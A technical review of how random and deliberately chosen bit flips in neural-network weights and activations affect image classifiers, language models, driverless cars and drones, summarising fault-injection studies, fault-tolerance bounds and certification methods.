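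The width of a layer also matters. Each block in Phi expands its list of 3,072 numbers to 16,384 and then reduces it again. In the last block, Huang and colleagues found that the expanding layer tolerated flips best, while flips in the reducing layer cut accuracy on the yes-or-no questions from 84.00 to 76.78 per cent. They think expansion dilutes an error among many correct numbers and reduction concentrates it. Errors in earlier blocks did less harm because later blocks could partly correct them.

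### What comes out, and how often

An error may vanish before it reaches the output. If it doesn't, the output may be slightly wrong, such as a steering angle of 2.1 degrees instead of 2.0, which the car corrects a moment later. The output may also be plausible but wrong, such as a firm left turn on a straight road. Or the program may crash or produce an invalid number such as NaN, which spreads quickly because any sum that includes it is also NaN. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that ten or more random bit flips in a robot controller's bfloat16 weights were enough to produce NaN.

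A plausible wrong output, unlike a crash or a NaN, looks like normal operation. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) describes tests of a chip that classified images while in a proton beam. In one series of 100 images, the first 61 answers were as expected, but the remaining 39 were all "bird", although the set contained no birds. Each answer took about 24 milliseconds, so the chip was wrong for almost a second. Its operating system logged no error, and every health indicator stayed normal. In another run the operating system failed, and the researchers had to switch off the beam and cut the power before the chip would start again.

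Chai and colleagues measured how often such outcomes occur in six language models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. They ran each model 4,000 times on a graphics processor, with between one and eight random bit flips in the data that its instructions were using. With one flip, 78.3 per cent of runs on average gave exactly the right output, and 21.7 per cent crashed or gave a different one. With eight flips, 85.6 per cent went wrong. If each flip independently had a 21.7 per cent chance of making a run go wrong, eight flips would do so 85.9 per cent of the time. The flips therefore seem to have acted almost independently.

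Most failures were crashes. In a separate test, flips in the lower bits crashed about 17 per cent of runs and silently changed the output in fewer than 1 per cent. Flips in the top exponent bit caused silent errors in up to 23.4 per cent of runs for GPT-2 models and up to 24.2 per cent for Llama 3.2 models. Many crashes occurred because the flip changed a memory address, and the processor then tried to read or write somewhere it was not allowed to. An experiment that flips bits only in stored weights cannot produce this kind of crash, so wrong answers will make up a larger share of its failures.

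These figures do not apply directly to a car. Chai and colleagues counted any change in the words of the output as a silent error, including changes that a reader would not mind. When a controller outputs a steering angle, almost every surviving error changes the angle a little, and the important measure is how far the car moves as a result. Single flips also poorly represent the multi-bit errors recorded in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*. Zhao and colleagues argue that random flips in driving networks rarely reach the few weights that noticeably affect the car's motion. A test with a modest number of random flips could easily miss all of those weights.

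## How much damage a network tolerates, and where

In 2017 Cheney and colleagues measured how much they could damage AlexNet before it stopped recognising photographs, and found that this depended mostly on which layer they damaged. AlexNet's first five layers are convolutional and pick out features such as edges and parts of objects. The last three are dense layers, in which every unit receives every output of the layer before it, and they match those features to 1,000 categories.

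The researchers damaged a trained network one layer at a time, without retraining it. Their main measure was top-5 accuracy, which is how often the right label is among the network's five best guesses. The intact network scored 0.791, and random guessing would score 0.005.

### Three ways to damage AlexNet

To remove connections, Cheney and colleagues set a random share of a layer's weights to zero.

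| Damaged layer | Weights in the layer | Top-5 accuracy with half the connections removed |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 34,848 | 0.269 |
| Second convolutional | 307,200 | 0.607 |
| Third, fourth or fifth convolutional | 442,368 to 884,736 | at least 0.708 |
| First or second dense | 37.7 million and 16.8 million | at least 0.753 |

Losing 30 per cent of the connections in the first layer did more harm than losing 70 per cent in the third, fourth or fifth. The dense layers were so tolerant that the network kept more than 95 per cent of its accuracy when the first of them lost 80 per cent of its weights, about 30 million. Cheney and colleagues were not surprised, because the first two dense layers had been trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

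The fragile first layer holds only about one in 1,750 of AlexNet's 61 million weights, while the first dense layer holds 62 per cent of them. If particles struck the stored weights at random, most would hit the layers that best tolerate missing weights.

Removing whole units, which in a convolutional layer are complete filters, did more harm than removing the same share of connections. Removing 30 per cent of the first layer's 96 filters cut accuracy by more than 70 per cent, to below 0.24. Removing half of them cut it by more than 95 per cent, to below 0.04, whereas removing half the connections left it at 0.269. The only exception was in the second convolutional layer, where removing 90 per cent of the units did about as much harm as removing 90 per cent of the connections.

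Cheney and colleagues suggested that a filter may hold information that no other filter has. For example, a filter in AlexNet's first layer that detects vertical edges may still respond to them after losing half of its 363 weights, only less reliably. If the whole filter fails, perhaps nothing else in the layer detects vertical edges.

The way accuracy fell supports this for the second to fifth layers. Accuracy fell almost in a straight line as filters were removed, as would be expected if each filter carried different information. When connections were removed, accuracy barely changed until a large share was gone, then dropped quickly. In the first layer, removing the first few filters caused most of the loss, which suggests that filters there are useful mainly in combination. Cheney and colleagues thought the first layer might be fragile because it receives only pixels, while later layers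 receive many overlapping features. Early damage also passes through more layers on its way to the output, but they doubted that this fully explained the difference, since the third, fourth and fifth layers were about equally tolerant.

The last set of experiments added random noise to every weight in a layer, scaled to the standard deviation of that layer's weights. Noise of one standard deviation lowered accuracy by less than 6 per cent when added to layers after the second convolutional layer. The deeper VGG-16 behaved much the same, but noise in its second convolutional layer lowered accuracy by only 3.56 per cent, so an early layer is not always fragile.

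This noise is much more like drift in an analog chip than a flipped bit. In AlexNet's third convolutional layer, the weights have a standard deviation of 0.018, and the largest is 0.606. If the computer stored these weights as 8-bit integers, flipping a sign bit would change a weight by about 0.61, or 34 standard deviations. Noise of one or two standard deviations practically never changes a weight that much, and setting a weight to zero can only reduce its size. The 2017 experiments therefore tested missing weights and small errors, but not errors as large as a flipped sign bit can cause.

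### A drone network that was weakest near its output

Wan and colleagues did test wildly wrong weights, and in 2021 reported nearly the opposite pattern. Their simulated drone used a neural network to choose one of 25 actions from each camera image. They flipped random bits in one layer at a time and measured how far the drone flew before it hit something. Flips in the first two convolutional layers did the least harm. The most vulnerable layer was the second fully connected (dense) layer, which sets the action.

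The kind of damage probably explains much of the disagreement. Cheney and colleagues scaled their noise to each layer, but flipping a given bit in a fixed-point weight changes it by the same amount in every layer. In the narrowest format that Wan and colleagues tried, flipping the sign bit changes any weight by 16. If AlexNet used this format, that change would be about 290 standard deviations of the weights in its first convolutional layer and nearly 7,000 in its first dense layer. The drone's network had different weights, but dense layers often have small weights because each unit adds up many products.

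The number of flipped bits also matters. If each weight took up 16 bits, a bit error rate of one in 10,000 would leave about 56 wrong bits in AlexNet's first layer and about 60,000 in its first dense layer. If connections are only missing, the share that remains matters most, because those connections still work. But the number of wrong weights may matter more than the share when a single one can dominate a sum.

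Wan and colleagues explain their result by saying that ReLU and max-pooling mask faults in the first two layers, while the third convolutional layer has no pooling after it. But AlexNet also has ReLU and max-pooling after its first two layers, and its first layer was still the most fragile. Pooling cannot restore a feature that a deleted filter used to detect. It also helps less against a wrong weight than against a single wrong activation, because the wrong weight affects all the values that pooling chooses between.

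The tasks differ as well. If the drone's network scores its two best actions 0.62 and 0.58, an error of 0.05 in either score can change what the drone does. In a classifier, the same error might swap the first and second guesses without changing top-5 accuracy.

### Transformers and robot controllers

*Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) still cites the 2017 result as evidence that lower layers are more fragile. Experiments on newer networks only partly support that claim.

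*DRIFT* (Wen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in diffusion transformers, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it over tens or hundreds of steps. The researchers flipped bits in the results of calculations and compared the images with those from a fault-free run. The first transformer block was clearly less robust than the middle and later ones. The embedding layers, which supply information such as the text prompt, were at least as sensitive, although they have far fewer parameters. Every block uses their output at every step, so an error there reaches the whole network.

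Wen and colleagues suspect that later blocks are safer because each block adds its result to a list of numbers passing through the network. A late block changes only a small part of that list, so an error in its result matters less. They did not test this hypothesis separately.

The effect of an error also depended on when it occurred. Errors in the first steps could change the layout of the picture, while later ones mostly left local specks or odd textures. When Wen and colleagues corrupted a pixel halfway through, it moved back towards its correct value over the remaining steps, and small errors often vanished by the end. Some robot controllers also produce movements by gradually refining random noise, and they might recover from a brief fault in the same way. A wrong stored weight would be harder to recover from, because it adds a new error at every step.

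*Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a search for the most damaging bits in controllers, including one called π0. Because the search did not flip bits at random, its results show where faults can do the most damage, not where random faults usually do damage. Most of the 100 worst flips in π0 were generally in the last layer of the part that generates movements, although one version of the search found 44 in that part's first layer and 43 in its last. In a controller that computes its movements in a single pass, the worst bits were mainly in one of the earliest layers and in the layer that outputs the movement.

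In the language models that Huang and colleagues tested, the last block was more vulnerable than earlier ones, the opposite of the pattern in the image generators. Chai and colleagues conclude that a language model's vulnerability depends mainly on the difficulty of its task, its size and its architecture, so a ranking of layers from one model may not hold for another.

These studies suggest that damage near the input or output is often worse than damage in the middle. The worse end differed between studies, and the faults they used were too different for a ranking to mean much. For a machine that moves, the drone result deserves more weight because it shows how random flips in each layer affected simulated motion. However, it comes from one small network, so a designer would have to repeat the test on the network that will steer the machine.

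### A limit on how far the output can move

Repeating the test for every possible combination of faults is impractical. In *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017) considered a chip with 150 units that might lose 50 of them to radiation over ten years. There are about 2 × 10^40 ways to lose 50 units out of 150, and the tester would have to try each one on every possible input. They also tested a network with 48 hidden units (those between the input and the output), and trying every loss of up to five units on 60,000 images of handwritten digits took about two months.

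Two of the three researchers, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, had worked out an alternative that uses the network's weights and structure to calculate a limit on the damage (*When Neurons Fail*, 2017). They distinguish between crashed units and "Byzantine" units, which can send any value. A crashed unit stops sending anything, and the rest of the network treats its output as 0. The units that Cheney and colleagues deleted had in effect crashed, whereas a unit with a flipped exponent bit in one of its weights is closer to Byzantine.

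The simplest case is a network with one hidden layer of 100 units. Each unit's output y is between 0 and 1. The network multiplies each y by a weight w and adds the products to get its output. When a unit crashes, its product w × y disappears from the sum. Since y is at most 1, the sum changes by at most the size of w. If every weight is between −0.02 and 0.02, losing 5 units shifts the network's output by at most 5 × 0.02 = 0.1.

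A network can tolerate failed units if its normal error is far enough below the error the task allows. For example, if the intact network is always within 0.05 of the ideal output and the task allows an error of 0.15, the network can lose any 5 units, because that loss shifts the output by at most 0.1. A network whose normal error already reaches the limit has no such guarantee. Most networks have some spare capacity because designers rarely build them with the smallest possible number of units. Designers can also add capacity on purpose by replacing each unit with two copies, each with half the original outgoing weight. The intact output stays the same, but losing 5 units now shifts it by at most 0.05.

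If the 5 lost units are one layer earlier, the error first passes through another 100 units:

1. Each of these 100 units loses up to five products from its sum, so the sum changes by at most 5 × 0.02 = 0.1.
2. The unit passes its sum through an activation function. If the function's slope is never steeper than 1, the unit's output also changes by at most 0.1.
3. The final sum multiplies each of the 100 changed outputs by a weight of at most 0.02, so the network's output shifts by at most 100 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.2.

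Each further layer repeats the last two steps. If every layer has N units and no weight larger than w, the limit is

shift ≤ f × C × w × (K × N × w)^d

where f is the number of failed units, C is the largest error that one of them can pass on, K is the steepest slope of the activation function, and d is the number of hidden layers between the damage and the output. For damage in several layers, one adds up the limits.

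In the example, K × N × w is 2, so the limit doubles with every layer between the damage and the output. The standard sigmoid, an S-shaped function, has a slope of at most one quarter, which lowers the factor to 0.5. Damage far from the output then has a lower limit than damage close to it. El Mhamdi and colleagues saw such a reversal in small random networks when they varied the slope. The theory therefore does not predict that the first layer is always the most fragile, which fits the differing results for AlexNet and the drone.

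In this example, C is 1 for a crashed unit, but for an arbitrarily wrong unit it depends on which values the hardware can represent. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that if there is no limit on the value a unit can send, no network tolerates even one such unit. A fixed-point format that covers -16 to 16 sets a limit. A unit that should send 1 could send -16, an error of 17, which shifts the output by 0.34 if the weight is 0.02. In bfloat16, a unit can send numbers above 10^38, so the limit is too large to be useful. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui define C as the largest value sent, which would be 16 for the fixed-point format, but it is safer to use the largest error, 17.

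The same reasoning applies to small errors in every unit. If all 100 units in the last hidden layer are off by up to 0.01, for example because of analog drift, the output shifts by at most 100 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.02.

### Why the limits are loose

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui call their bounds tight, meaning that some network, input and set of failures could reach them. The 5 lost units would shift the output by the full 0.1 only if they all had the largest weight, with the same sign, and all sent nearly 1 for the same input. That shift would use up the network's margin only if the intact network's error on that input were already at its maximum and in the same direction. If the lost weights typically have a size of 0.005 and the units typically send 0.3, the shift is at most about 5 × 0.005 × 0.3 = 0.0075, and less if some of the weights have opposite signs.

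Depth makes the problem worse. If the 5 lost units are five layers earlier, the formula gives a limit of 3.2 on the shift in output. But the final sum has 100 inputs, each of which can change by at most 1 and has a weight of at most 0.02, so the output cannot shift by more than 2. The formula's limit is correct here but useless, and many networks are far deeper.

El Mhamdi and colleagues derived a limit on the average error, over all inputs and all choices of crashed units, by using the average size of the weights in each layer instead of the largest weight. In their random networks with ReLU, the worst error on any input was about 100 times larger than the worst error on a typical input.

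They also used the average limit to compare small networks trained to read digits. For one network with three crashes, the limit was above 0.15. The real average error could still be below 0.15, because it may be much smaller than the limit, but they concluded that the network could not tolerate three crashes at that error level. A limit below 0.15 would have shown that it could.

### Certificates for wrong weights

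A certificate is a mathematical proof that the output stays within stated bounds for every change of a given kind. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that research on such proofs normally considers changes to the input, such as slightly altered pixels. But bit flips, particle strikes, analog variation and rounding change the weights, so the paper gives each stored number its own range of possible values. A proof could then cover a large error in one weight while the others stay exact, or small errors in all of them.

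It also accounts for weights that the network uses more than once. Suppose the output is 0.5 × a + 0.5 × b, where a and b are both 1 and the computer reads both 0.5s from the same place in memory. If a fault changes the stored number to 0.6, the output rises from 1.0 to 1.2. A calculation that treats this as one wrong connection would predict 1.1, an unsafe underestimate. If the output is instead 0.5 × a - 0.5 × b, the two errors cancel, but a calculation that treats them as independent would allow for a shift of 0.2, which cannot happen. This matters a lot in convolutional layers, where one wrong weight can affect thousands of sums.

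*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) concerns networks that store their weights as integers, so the possible faults can be counted. Flipping one bit of an 8-bit weight of 3 can only change it to 2, 1, 7, 11, 19, 35, 67 or -125. If the PR2 robot's network of 92,000 parameters used 8-bit weights, it would have about 736,000 possible single flips and some 270 billion possible pairs of flips. Each pair could matter for a different camera image.

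Proving that the output stays within bounds for every value between -125 and 67 can take less work than checking the eight possible flipped values separately. If the proof succeeds, it covers every possible flip. If it fails, the network may still be safe, because the output may go out of bounds only for a value such as -60, which no single flip can produce. Much of the difficulty in certifying a large network comes from having to choose between exact methods, which are slow, and faster methods that can fail to prove a safe network safe.

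*Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* also describes earlier work that calculates how far weights can move before a network loses accuracy. These calculations suit analog drift or rounding, but they are probably less useful for a flipped sign bit, which can move a weight by dozens of standard deviations at once.

A certificate also covers only the faults included in its proof. A proof that considers only wrong stored weights assumes that the chip does arithmetic correctly and fetches each weight from the right address, so it does not cover a defective multiplier.

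### Why accuracy does not settle safety

A fault can be dangerous even if it barely changes a network's overall accuracy. Removing a single output unit from AlexNet stops it from ever predicting one of its 1,000 categories, but would lower its top-5 accuracy only from 0.791 to about 0.790. If that category were traffic lights, a car that relied on the network would miss every one. A much larger loss of accuracy might be harmless if it came from confusing breeds of dog.

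Averages over many damaged networks can also hide rare, severe failures. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials in which researchers flipped random bits in a small language model with 8-bit weights and measured perplexity, a score that rises as the model gets worse at predicting text. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most trials, but in 26 (5.2 per cent) it went above 100, which the researchers counted as catastrophic. The highest value was 6,442. The researchers also found single bits that could cause a catastrophic failure on their own.

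Cheney and colleagues averaged three to five runs for each level of damage. If 5.2 per cent of damage patterns were catastrophic, five runs would include none of them about 77 per cent of the time. The averages are good evidence of what usually happens to AlexNet, but a safety case also has to cover failures that occur in one trial out of twenty.

Even a certified limit on the error in a controller's output does not determine how far the vehicle will stray from its path. Suppose a fault is certified to change a drone's sideways velocity by at most 0.1 metres per second. Within that limit, an error that alternates quickly between left and right barely moves the drone off its path, but a constant leftward error at that limit moves it a metre in ten seconds unless the damaged network corrects the drift.

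In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, three selected bit flips caused a simulated robot arm to fail all 50 of its attempts. The flips changed the arm's commands by an average of 0.105 per step. The researchers call this change modest, although it is about 62 per cent of the normal size of a command. They attribute the failures to errors that built up over roughly 200 steps.

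## Driverless cars: from a wrong output to a collision

A neural network's output usually passes through several other programs before it moves a car, and each of them can shrink an error or pass it on. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes a common arrangement in which neural networks find lanes, vehicles and pedestrians in data from cameras and laser scanners. A tracker merges these detections into a world model, a running record of where each object is and how it is moving. A planner uses the world model to work out a path and a speed, and a low-level controller turns the plan into throttle, brake and steering commands.

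The tracker gives each new detection only limited weight. Suppose a vehicle ahead stays 40 metres away, a fault makes the network output 80, and the tracker moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards each new output. After one wrong output the estimate is 48 metres, and correct outputs bring it back towards 40. After ten wrong outputs in a row it is about 76 metres, and the planner will allow a speed that is far too high. Real trackers are more elaborate, but an error that lasts long enough can still pull their estimates away from the true distance.

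The low-level controller also smooths out sudden jumps. It is often a PID controller, which compares, for example, the planned speed with the measured speed and sets the throttle according to the size of the gap, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. If a fault corrupts the throttle command after this step, only the car's mass smooths the error.

### The safety margin

Whether a wrong command is dangerous depends on how much room the car has. Jha and colleagues measure this room as the safety potential, which is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything minus the distance it needs to stop when braking as hard as is comfortable. They calculate it both along the road and sideways, counting the lane boundary as an obstacle, and regard the car as safe while both values are above zero. A car with a negative safety potential may still avoid a crash, because it may be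 able to brake harder than is comfortable or the vehicle ahead may move away.

A car that travels at speed v and brakes at a constant rate b has a stopping distance of v² / 2b. At 33.5 metres per second, with braking at 6 m/s², this is 33.5² / 12, or 93.5 metres. If the controller makes 30 decisions a second and a fault makes the car accelerate at 2 m/s² for just one of them, the speed rises by 0.07 metres per second and the stopping distance by about 0.4 metres. If the error lasts a full second, the speed reaches 35.5 metres per second and the stopping distance grows by about 11.5 metres, to 105 metres. A car with a margin of 2 metres can still stop in time after one wrong decision, but not after a full second of error.

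The car also travels extra distance while the error lasts, especially if it should have been braking. The table adds this distance to the longer stopping distance.

| Length of the error | Margin lost if the car should have kept its speed | Margin lost if it should have been braking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 0.4 m | 1.5 m |
| 6 frames | 2.3 m | 9.0 m |
| 30 frames (1 second) | 12.5 m | 46.0 m |

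A 2-metre margin therefore survives five wrong frames at a steady speed, but only one if the car should already be braking.

### DriveFI and the rare dangerous moment

In 2019 Jha and colleagues built a fault-injection tool, DriveFI, and used it on two systems driving simulated cars, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo 3.0. They counted a hazard when the car came within a metre of an obstacle in its path or strayed 0.80 metres from the middle of its lane. About 5,000 random injections over several weeks caused no hazards, which puts an upper limit on the true hazard rate but does not prove that it is zero.

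In 2,400 of these runs, Jha and colleagues flipped bits in the results of graphics-processor instructions while DriveAV was driving. In 1.93 per cent of them, about 46 runs, the flip silently corrupted a throttle, brake or steering command, and the car recovered every time. In another 7.35 per cent, the software crashed or froze. They expected a car's backup systems to deal with those failures, but did not test this.

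They attribute the recoveries partly to the smoothing in the tracker and the PID controller. Production software also recalculates its commands 60 to 100 times a second, so a correct command soon replaces a wrong one. A wrong command may also do no harm on an empty stretch of road.

The flips in this experiment were brief, and Jha and colleagues never left a wrong weight in a network because they assumed that error-correcting memory protects stored data. They tested longer-lasting errors downstream by overwriting the outputs of whole software modules for 10 to 100 consecutive camera frames. In one DriveAV run, they corrupted the throttle for 30 frames, about 4 seconds at the study's 7.5 frames a second. The car sped up, then braked more than usual until it had corrected the error. In an Apollo run, a throttle error of the same length began too late for the car to stop, and it ended up in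 an unsafe state.

To find such moments faster, the researchers predicted which faults would push the safety margin below zero, using a statistical model of how errors pass between modules and equations for the car's motion. Each candidate fault replaced one module output in one frame with a fixed wrong value, such as full throttle, or deleted a pedestrian from the world model. Applying 41 kinds of fault to 7,200 frames from three Apollo scenarios gave about 295,000 candidates. The search picked 561 of them in less than four hours. In simulation, 460 of these caused hazards, and 95 per cent of the hazards were accidents involving a pedestrian.

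All 460 came from 68 of the 7,200 frames. One scenario contained no dangerous frames because every other vehicle was in a different lane. In the others, the danger was greatest when a pedestrian first entered the world model and when the car then began to brake. Turns were also dangerous if the lane markings vanished from the world model and the car had no vehicle ahead to follow.

Of the 561 faults, 24 per cent were in throttle commands and 18 per cent were in the PID controller's input. The search never selected the camera's classification of an object, probably because the system merges it with laser data before planning.

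About one candidate in 640 became a hazard. This rate doesn't measure how often real hardware faults would cause hazards, because the researchers wrote extreme values straight into the outputs, and few hardware faults would produce exactly full throttle. Each frame in their simulations also lasted about 0.13 seconds, four times as long as in the worked example, so each wrong command acted for longer.

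### Two flipped bits in openpilot

Jha and colleagues' experiments did not show what happens when a wrong weight stays in the network. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested this on Supercombo, openpilot's network, using the open-source driving simulator CARLA. The car cruised at 35 miles an hour, 50 metres behind another vehicle. Depending on the scenario, it then met a bend, a vehicle ahead that slowed down or stopped, or another car cutting in. Each run lasted 60 seconds unless an accident ended it sooner.

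During each run, they flipped two bits in the network's weights and left them flipped. They had used recorded drives to find bits that would distort the predicted path in a chosen direction, such as forwards or to the left. In the main test, they flipped the bits when the car was close to the vehicle ahead or to the edge of its lane. They tested five kinds of distortion in each of four scenarios and repeated each combination 20 times, for a total of 400 closed-loop runs.

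| Flipped bits | Moment | Following too closely | Leaving the lane | Hitting the vehicle ahead | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Dangerous | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Selected | Random | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Selected | Dangerous | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

When the faulty bits were chosen at random, the car drove almost as well as with an intact network. When they were selected deliberately, most runs ended in an accident, even if the moment was random. The choice of bits therefore mattered much more than the timing. However, the random moments all fell between 20 and 40 seconds into the run, when the car was travelling fast and the gap ahead had narrowed. Timing would probably have mattered more if the moments had been spread over an ordinary drive. Even in this comparison, choosing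 a dangerous moment cut the average time to a hazard from 6.5 to 3.64 seconds.

Zhao and colleagues also report finding 29.56 times as many critical faults as the best competing method. They appear to have added the two hazard rates to get this figure, which would mean counting a run twice if the car both left its lane and followed too closely.

Steering errors caused hazards fastest. Bits selected to steer the car right made it leave its lane in every run, after an average of 1.32 seconds. Bits selected to speed it up caused a following-distance hazard in 60 per cent of runs, after an average of 4.68 seconds. The sideways margin is smaller. If a steering error pushes a car sideways at 2 m/s², the car reaches DriveFI's limit of 0.80 metres in about 0.9 seconds. An unwanted acceleration of 2 m/s² would take about 2.4 seconds to use up a forward margin of 20 metres at 35 miles an hour.

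### Duration, location and traffic

The bits Zhao and colleagues selected did far more harm than DriveFI's random flips, partly because those selected bits stayed wrong. The tracker and the next correct commands can compensate for an error in one frame, but an error that recurs in every frame gradually shifts the tracker's estimate.

A lasting fault is also more likely to be present at a dangerous moment. In the Apollo scenarios, a one-frame fault was dangerous in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, so a brief fault at a random time would probably miss them. A wrong weight that stays in memory for the whole drive will still be there when a pedestrian steps into the road. If it has only a slight effect on an open road, it may go unnoticed until then.

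The harm a fault causes can depend on the traffic situation. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *ADDT*, ran driving software on a real embedded computer connected to a simulated road, and flipped bits in the software's perception, planning and control stages. Faults in the control stage did the most harm, especially in sharp turns and overtaking, where the car failed more often as the number of faults rose. Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, used a language model to generate more test scenarios for the same platform and found the same ranking of stages. Faults did the least harm when the car was following another vehicle. Overtaking was more sensitive to planning faults, because a late decision to change lanes can be as bad as a wrong one.

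The control stage in these tests was a conventional PID program, so the most harmful faults occurred outside the neural networks. Jha and colleagues likewise found perception more resilient than the other modules. These results are not very reassuring for a car whose network outputs steering directly, because an error in the network's last layer goes directly into the steering command.

### What selected bits say about accidental ones

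A search for the worst bits shows that a dangerous fault exists, but not how often particles or worn-out circuits would cause one. Zhao and colleagues limited their search to the 100 most influential weights. In *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software* (2024), Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues counted about 5.8 million weights in the convolutional layers of Supercombo. A random bit flip in those layers would therefore hit one of the 100 about once in 58,000 times, and flipping most of the bits in those weights may do little harm.

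The search could also pick its two bits from different weights. If those bits were in different memory words, error-correcting memory would repair both. A single accidental fault is more likely to flip neighbouring bits than two distant bits that together push the car in the same direction.

These points make the selected-bit result seem remote from everyday accidents, but the random-bit result is probably too optimistic. Zhao and colleagues flipped only sign bits in their random tests. Real faults can also flip the top exponent bit, which is the dangerous one in that network's 32-bit floating-point format.

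Schmedding and colleagues ran a broader random test on openpilot in CARLA, flipping two random bits of a single weight before each of 1,000 runs. Hazards occurred in 2.6 per cent of the runs, and one run ended in an accident. In 21.4 per cent, openpilot gave control back to the driver, mostly because the planner could not find a workable path. Without faults, there were no hazards or handovers. So random flips often disturb the car, and the low accident rate depends partly on a driver who is ready to take over.

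When Schmedding and colleagues flipped bits in the 50 most influential weights, 22.7 per cent of runs led to a hazard. Zhao and colleagues also tested the 50 most influential weights as a comparison, but flipped only sign bits, and the hazard rate was the same as without faults. The choice of bits may not explain the whole difference, because the scenarios also differed and one team introduced faults from the start while the other did so later. Even so, the results suggest that testing only sign bits missed much of the harm that bit flips can cause.

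Schmedding and colleagues also found that openpilot's checks triggered fewer handovers when the faults were more harmful. The handover rate fell from 21.4 per cent with faults in random weights to 18.3 per cent with faults in the 50 most influential ones, although hazards became almost nine times as common. A wildly wrong output may leave the planner with no workable path, which triggers a warning, but a moderately wrong one can give it an easily followed path out of the lane.

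Zhao and colleagues report no handovers to the driver, so their accident rates do not show how many crashes an attentive driver would have prevented. They also do not measure how many a separate emergency-braking system would have prevented. A driver would probably have helped more with unwanted acceleration than with steering. In the 1.32 seconds before a typical rightward lane departure, a car at 35 miles an hour covers about 21 metres, and the driver would have to notice the swerve and correct it in that time.

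Most of these runs used an old version of openpilot, 0.8.9. Zhao and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on version 0.10.3, which has a redesigned network and stores its weights in a 16-bit format. They tested only faults that cause acceleration and used two of the four scenarios. Cars followed too closely in 35 per cent of runs, left their lane in 50 per cent and hit the vehicle ahead in 27.5 per cent. The newer network is therefore also vulnerable to these faults. But the retest included no runs with random bits, so it does not show whether the newer version is less vulnerable to accidental faults.

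These results all come from a simulator, which lets researchers crash a car hundreds of times under nearly identical conditions but may not realistically model a swerving car's tyres, the road surface or other drivers' reactions. Zhao and colleagues list tests on real vehicles as future work. The results are better evidence that two wrong bits can steer a car out of its lane than of how often a real car would crash.

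### Networks that drive end to end

Some driving systems replace much of the chain of modules with one network that turns camera images into a path or a steering command. Schmedding and colleagues tested Learning by Cheating (LBC), a network of this kind that researchers use widely. It takes in a camera image, the car's speed and an instruction such as "turn left", and outputs five points along the path ahead. A conventional controller then steers the car along a curve through those points.

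In 1,000 runs with two random bits flipped in one of LBC's weights, 5.9 per cent ended in an accident, compared with none in the fault-free runs. Hazards usually began within a second or two, and all of them led to a crash. The accident rate was much higher than openpilot's, and there was no driver to hand control back to. LBC is a research system without alerts or safety checks, so the difference reflects the software around the network as much as the network itself.

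The rate is close to 6.25 per cent, the chance that two random bits of a 32-bit weight include the top exponent bit. This may be a coincidence, but it is also what we would expect if that bit caused most of the crashes. In that case, the number format would affect the accident rate more than a small change in the network's design would.

An output that is only partly wrong can still cause a crash. During one left turn, a fault in LBC's last layer misplaced only one of the five points. The controller fitted its curve through all five, so the car swung too wide and hit a wall at the side of the road. A program that checked only whether most of the points were plausible would have missed the error.

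Besides a planned path, Supercombo outputs lane lines, road edges and the position of the vehicle ahead, so other software can check whether the path crosses a lane line or runs into that vehicle. LBC outputs only five points, which can't be checked against each other in this way. The check on Supercombo could still fail if the same wrong weight distorts both the path and the lane lines, which is likely when the damage is in the early layers that all the outputs share.

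Little research on newer end-to-end systems has examined internal faults. Yuan and Kurdahi tested PilotNet, a small network that turns front-camera images into steering commands, but only by dropping camera frames. It completed 98 per cent of sharp turns when 1 per cent of the frames were missing and about 85 per cent when 10 per cent were missing. Dropping frames does not change the network itself, so this result gives little indication of how errors in its weights would affect steering.

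*Argus* (2025), which proposes continuous hazard monitoring for end-to-end driving, found no earlier work on making such systems more resilient as a whole. No published test appears to have flipped weight bits in a large, modern end-to-end driving model. LBC has about 21 million weights in its convolutional layers and drives without safety checks, so its accident rate is a poor guide to that of the much larger systems now carrying passengers.

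## Drones, and learning during flight

When a car's controller fails, the car can often brake and wait at the roadside. A drone stays in the air only while its rotors turn, so it has to hover or land under control, and both require a working computer. On many drones, a small microcontroller keeps the aircraft level while a larger companion computer plans the route. This division helps if the companion computer crashes, but not if its neural network sends a wrong command that looks plausible, because the microcontroller will carry out the command even if it steers the drone into a wall.

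Drones also have little room for spare hardware. The Crazyflie, a research drone modelled in *BERRY* (Wan, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2023), weighs 27 grams, can carry 15 more and flies for at most seven minutes. *FRL-FI* (Wan, Anwar and colleagues, 2022) used a mathematical model to estimate the effect on a drone of carrying three copies of its computer and taking a majority vote. The extra hardware adds weight and uses more power, so the drone has to fly more slowly. Compared with a software check, triplication cut the safe flight distance of the DJI Spark, a small camera drone, by 87.8 per cent, but that of a drone from the AirSim simulator by only 9.3 per cent.

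### How far a faulty drone flies

In their 2021 study, Wan and colleagues found the drone's network most vulnerable near its output. They also compared faults in different kinds of data. The simulated drone flew indoors with no destination, and they again measured the average distance it flew before a collision, repeating each test 100 times.

Bit flips in the input images did little harm, because each flip affected only one frame and neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. Brief faults in activations shortened the flights more, since a wrong activation goes to every unit in the next layer. Flips in the weights did even more harm. Permanent faults in the memory that holds activations were the worst. They corrupted every decision and made the task impossible, and protecting only the stored weights would not guard against them.

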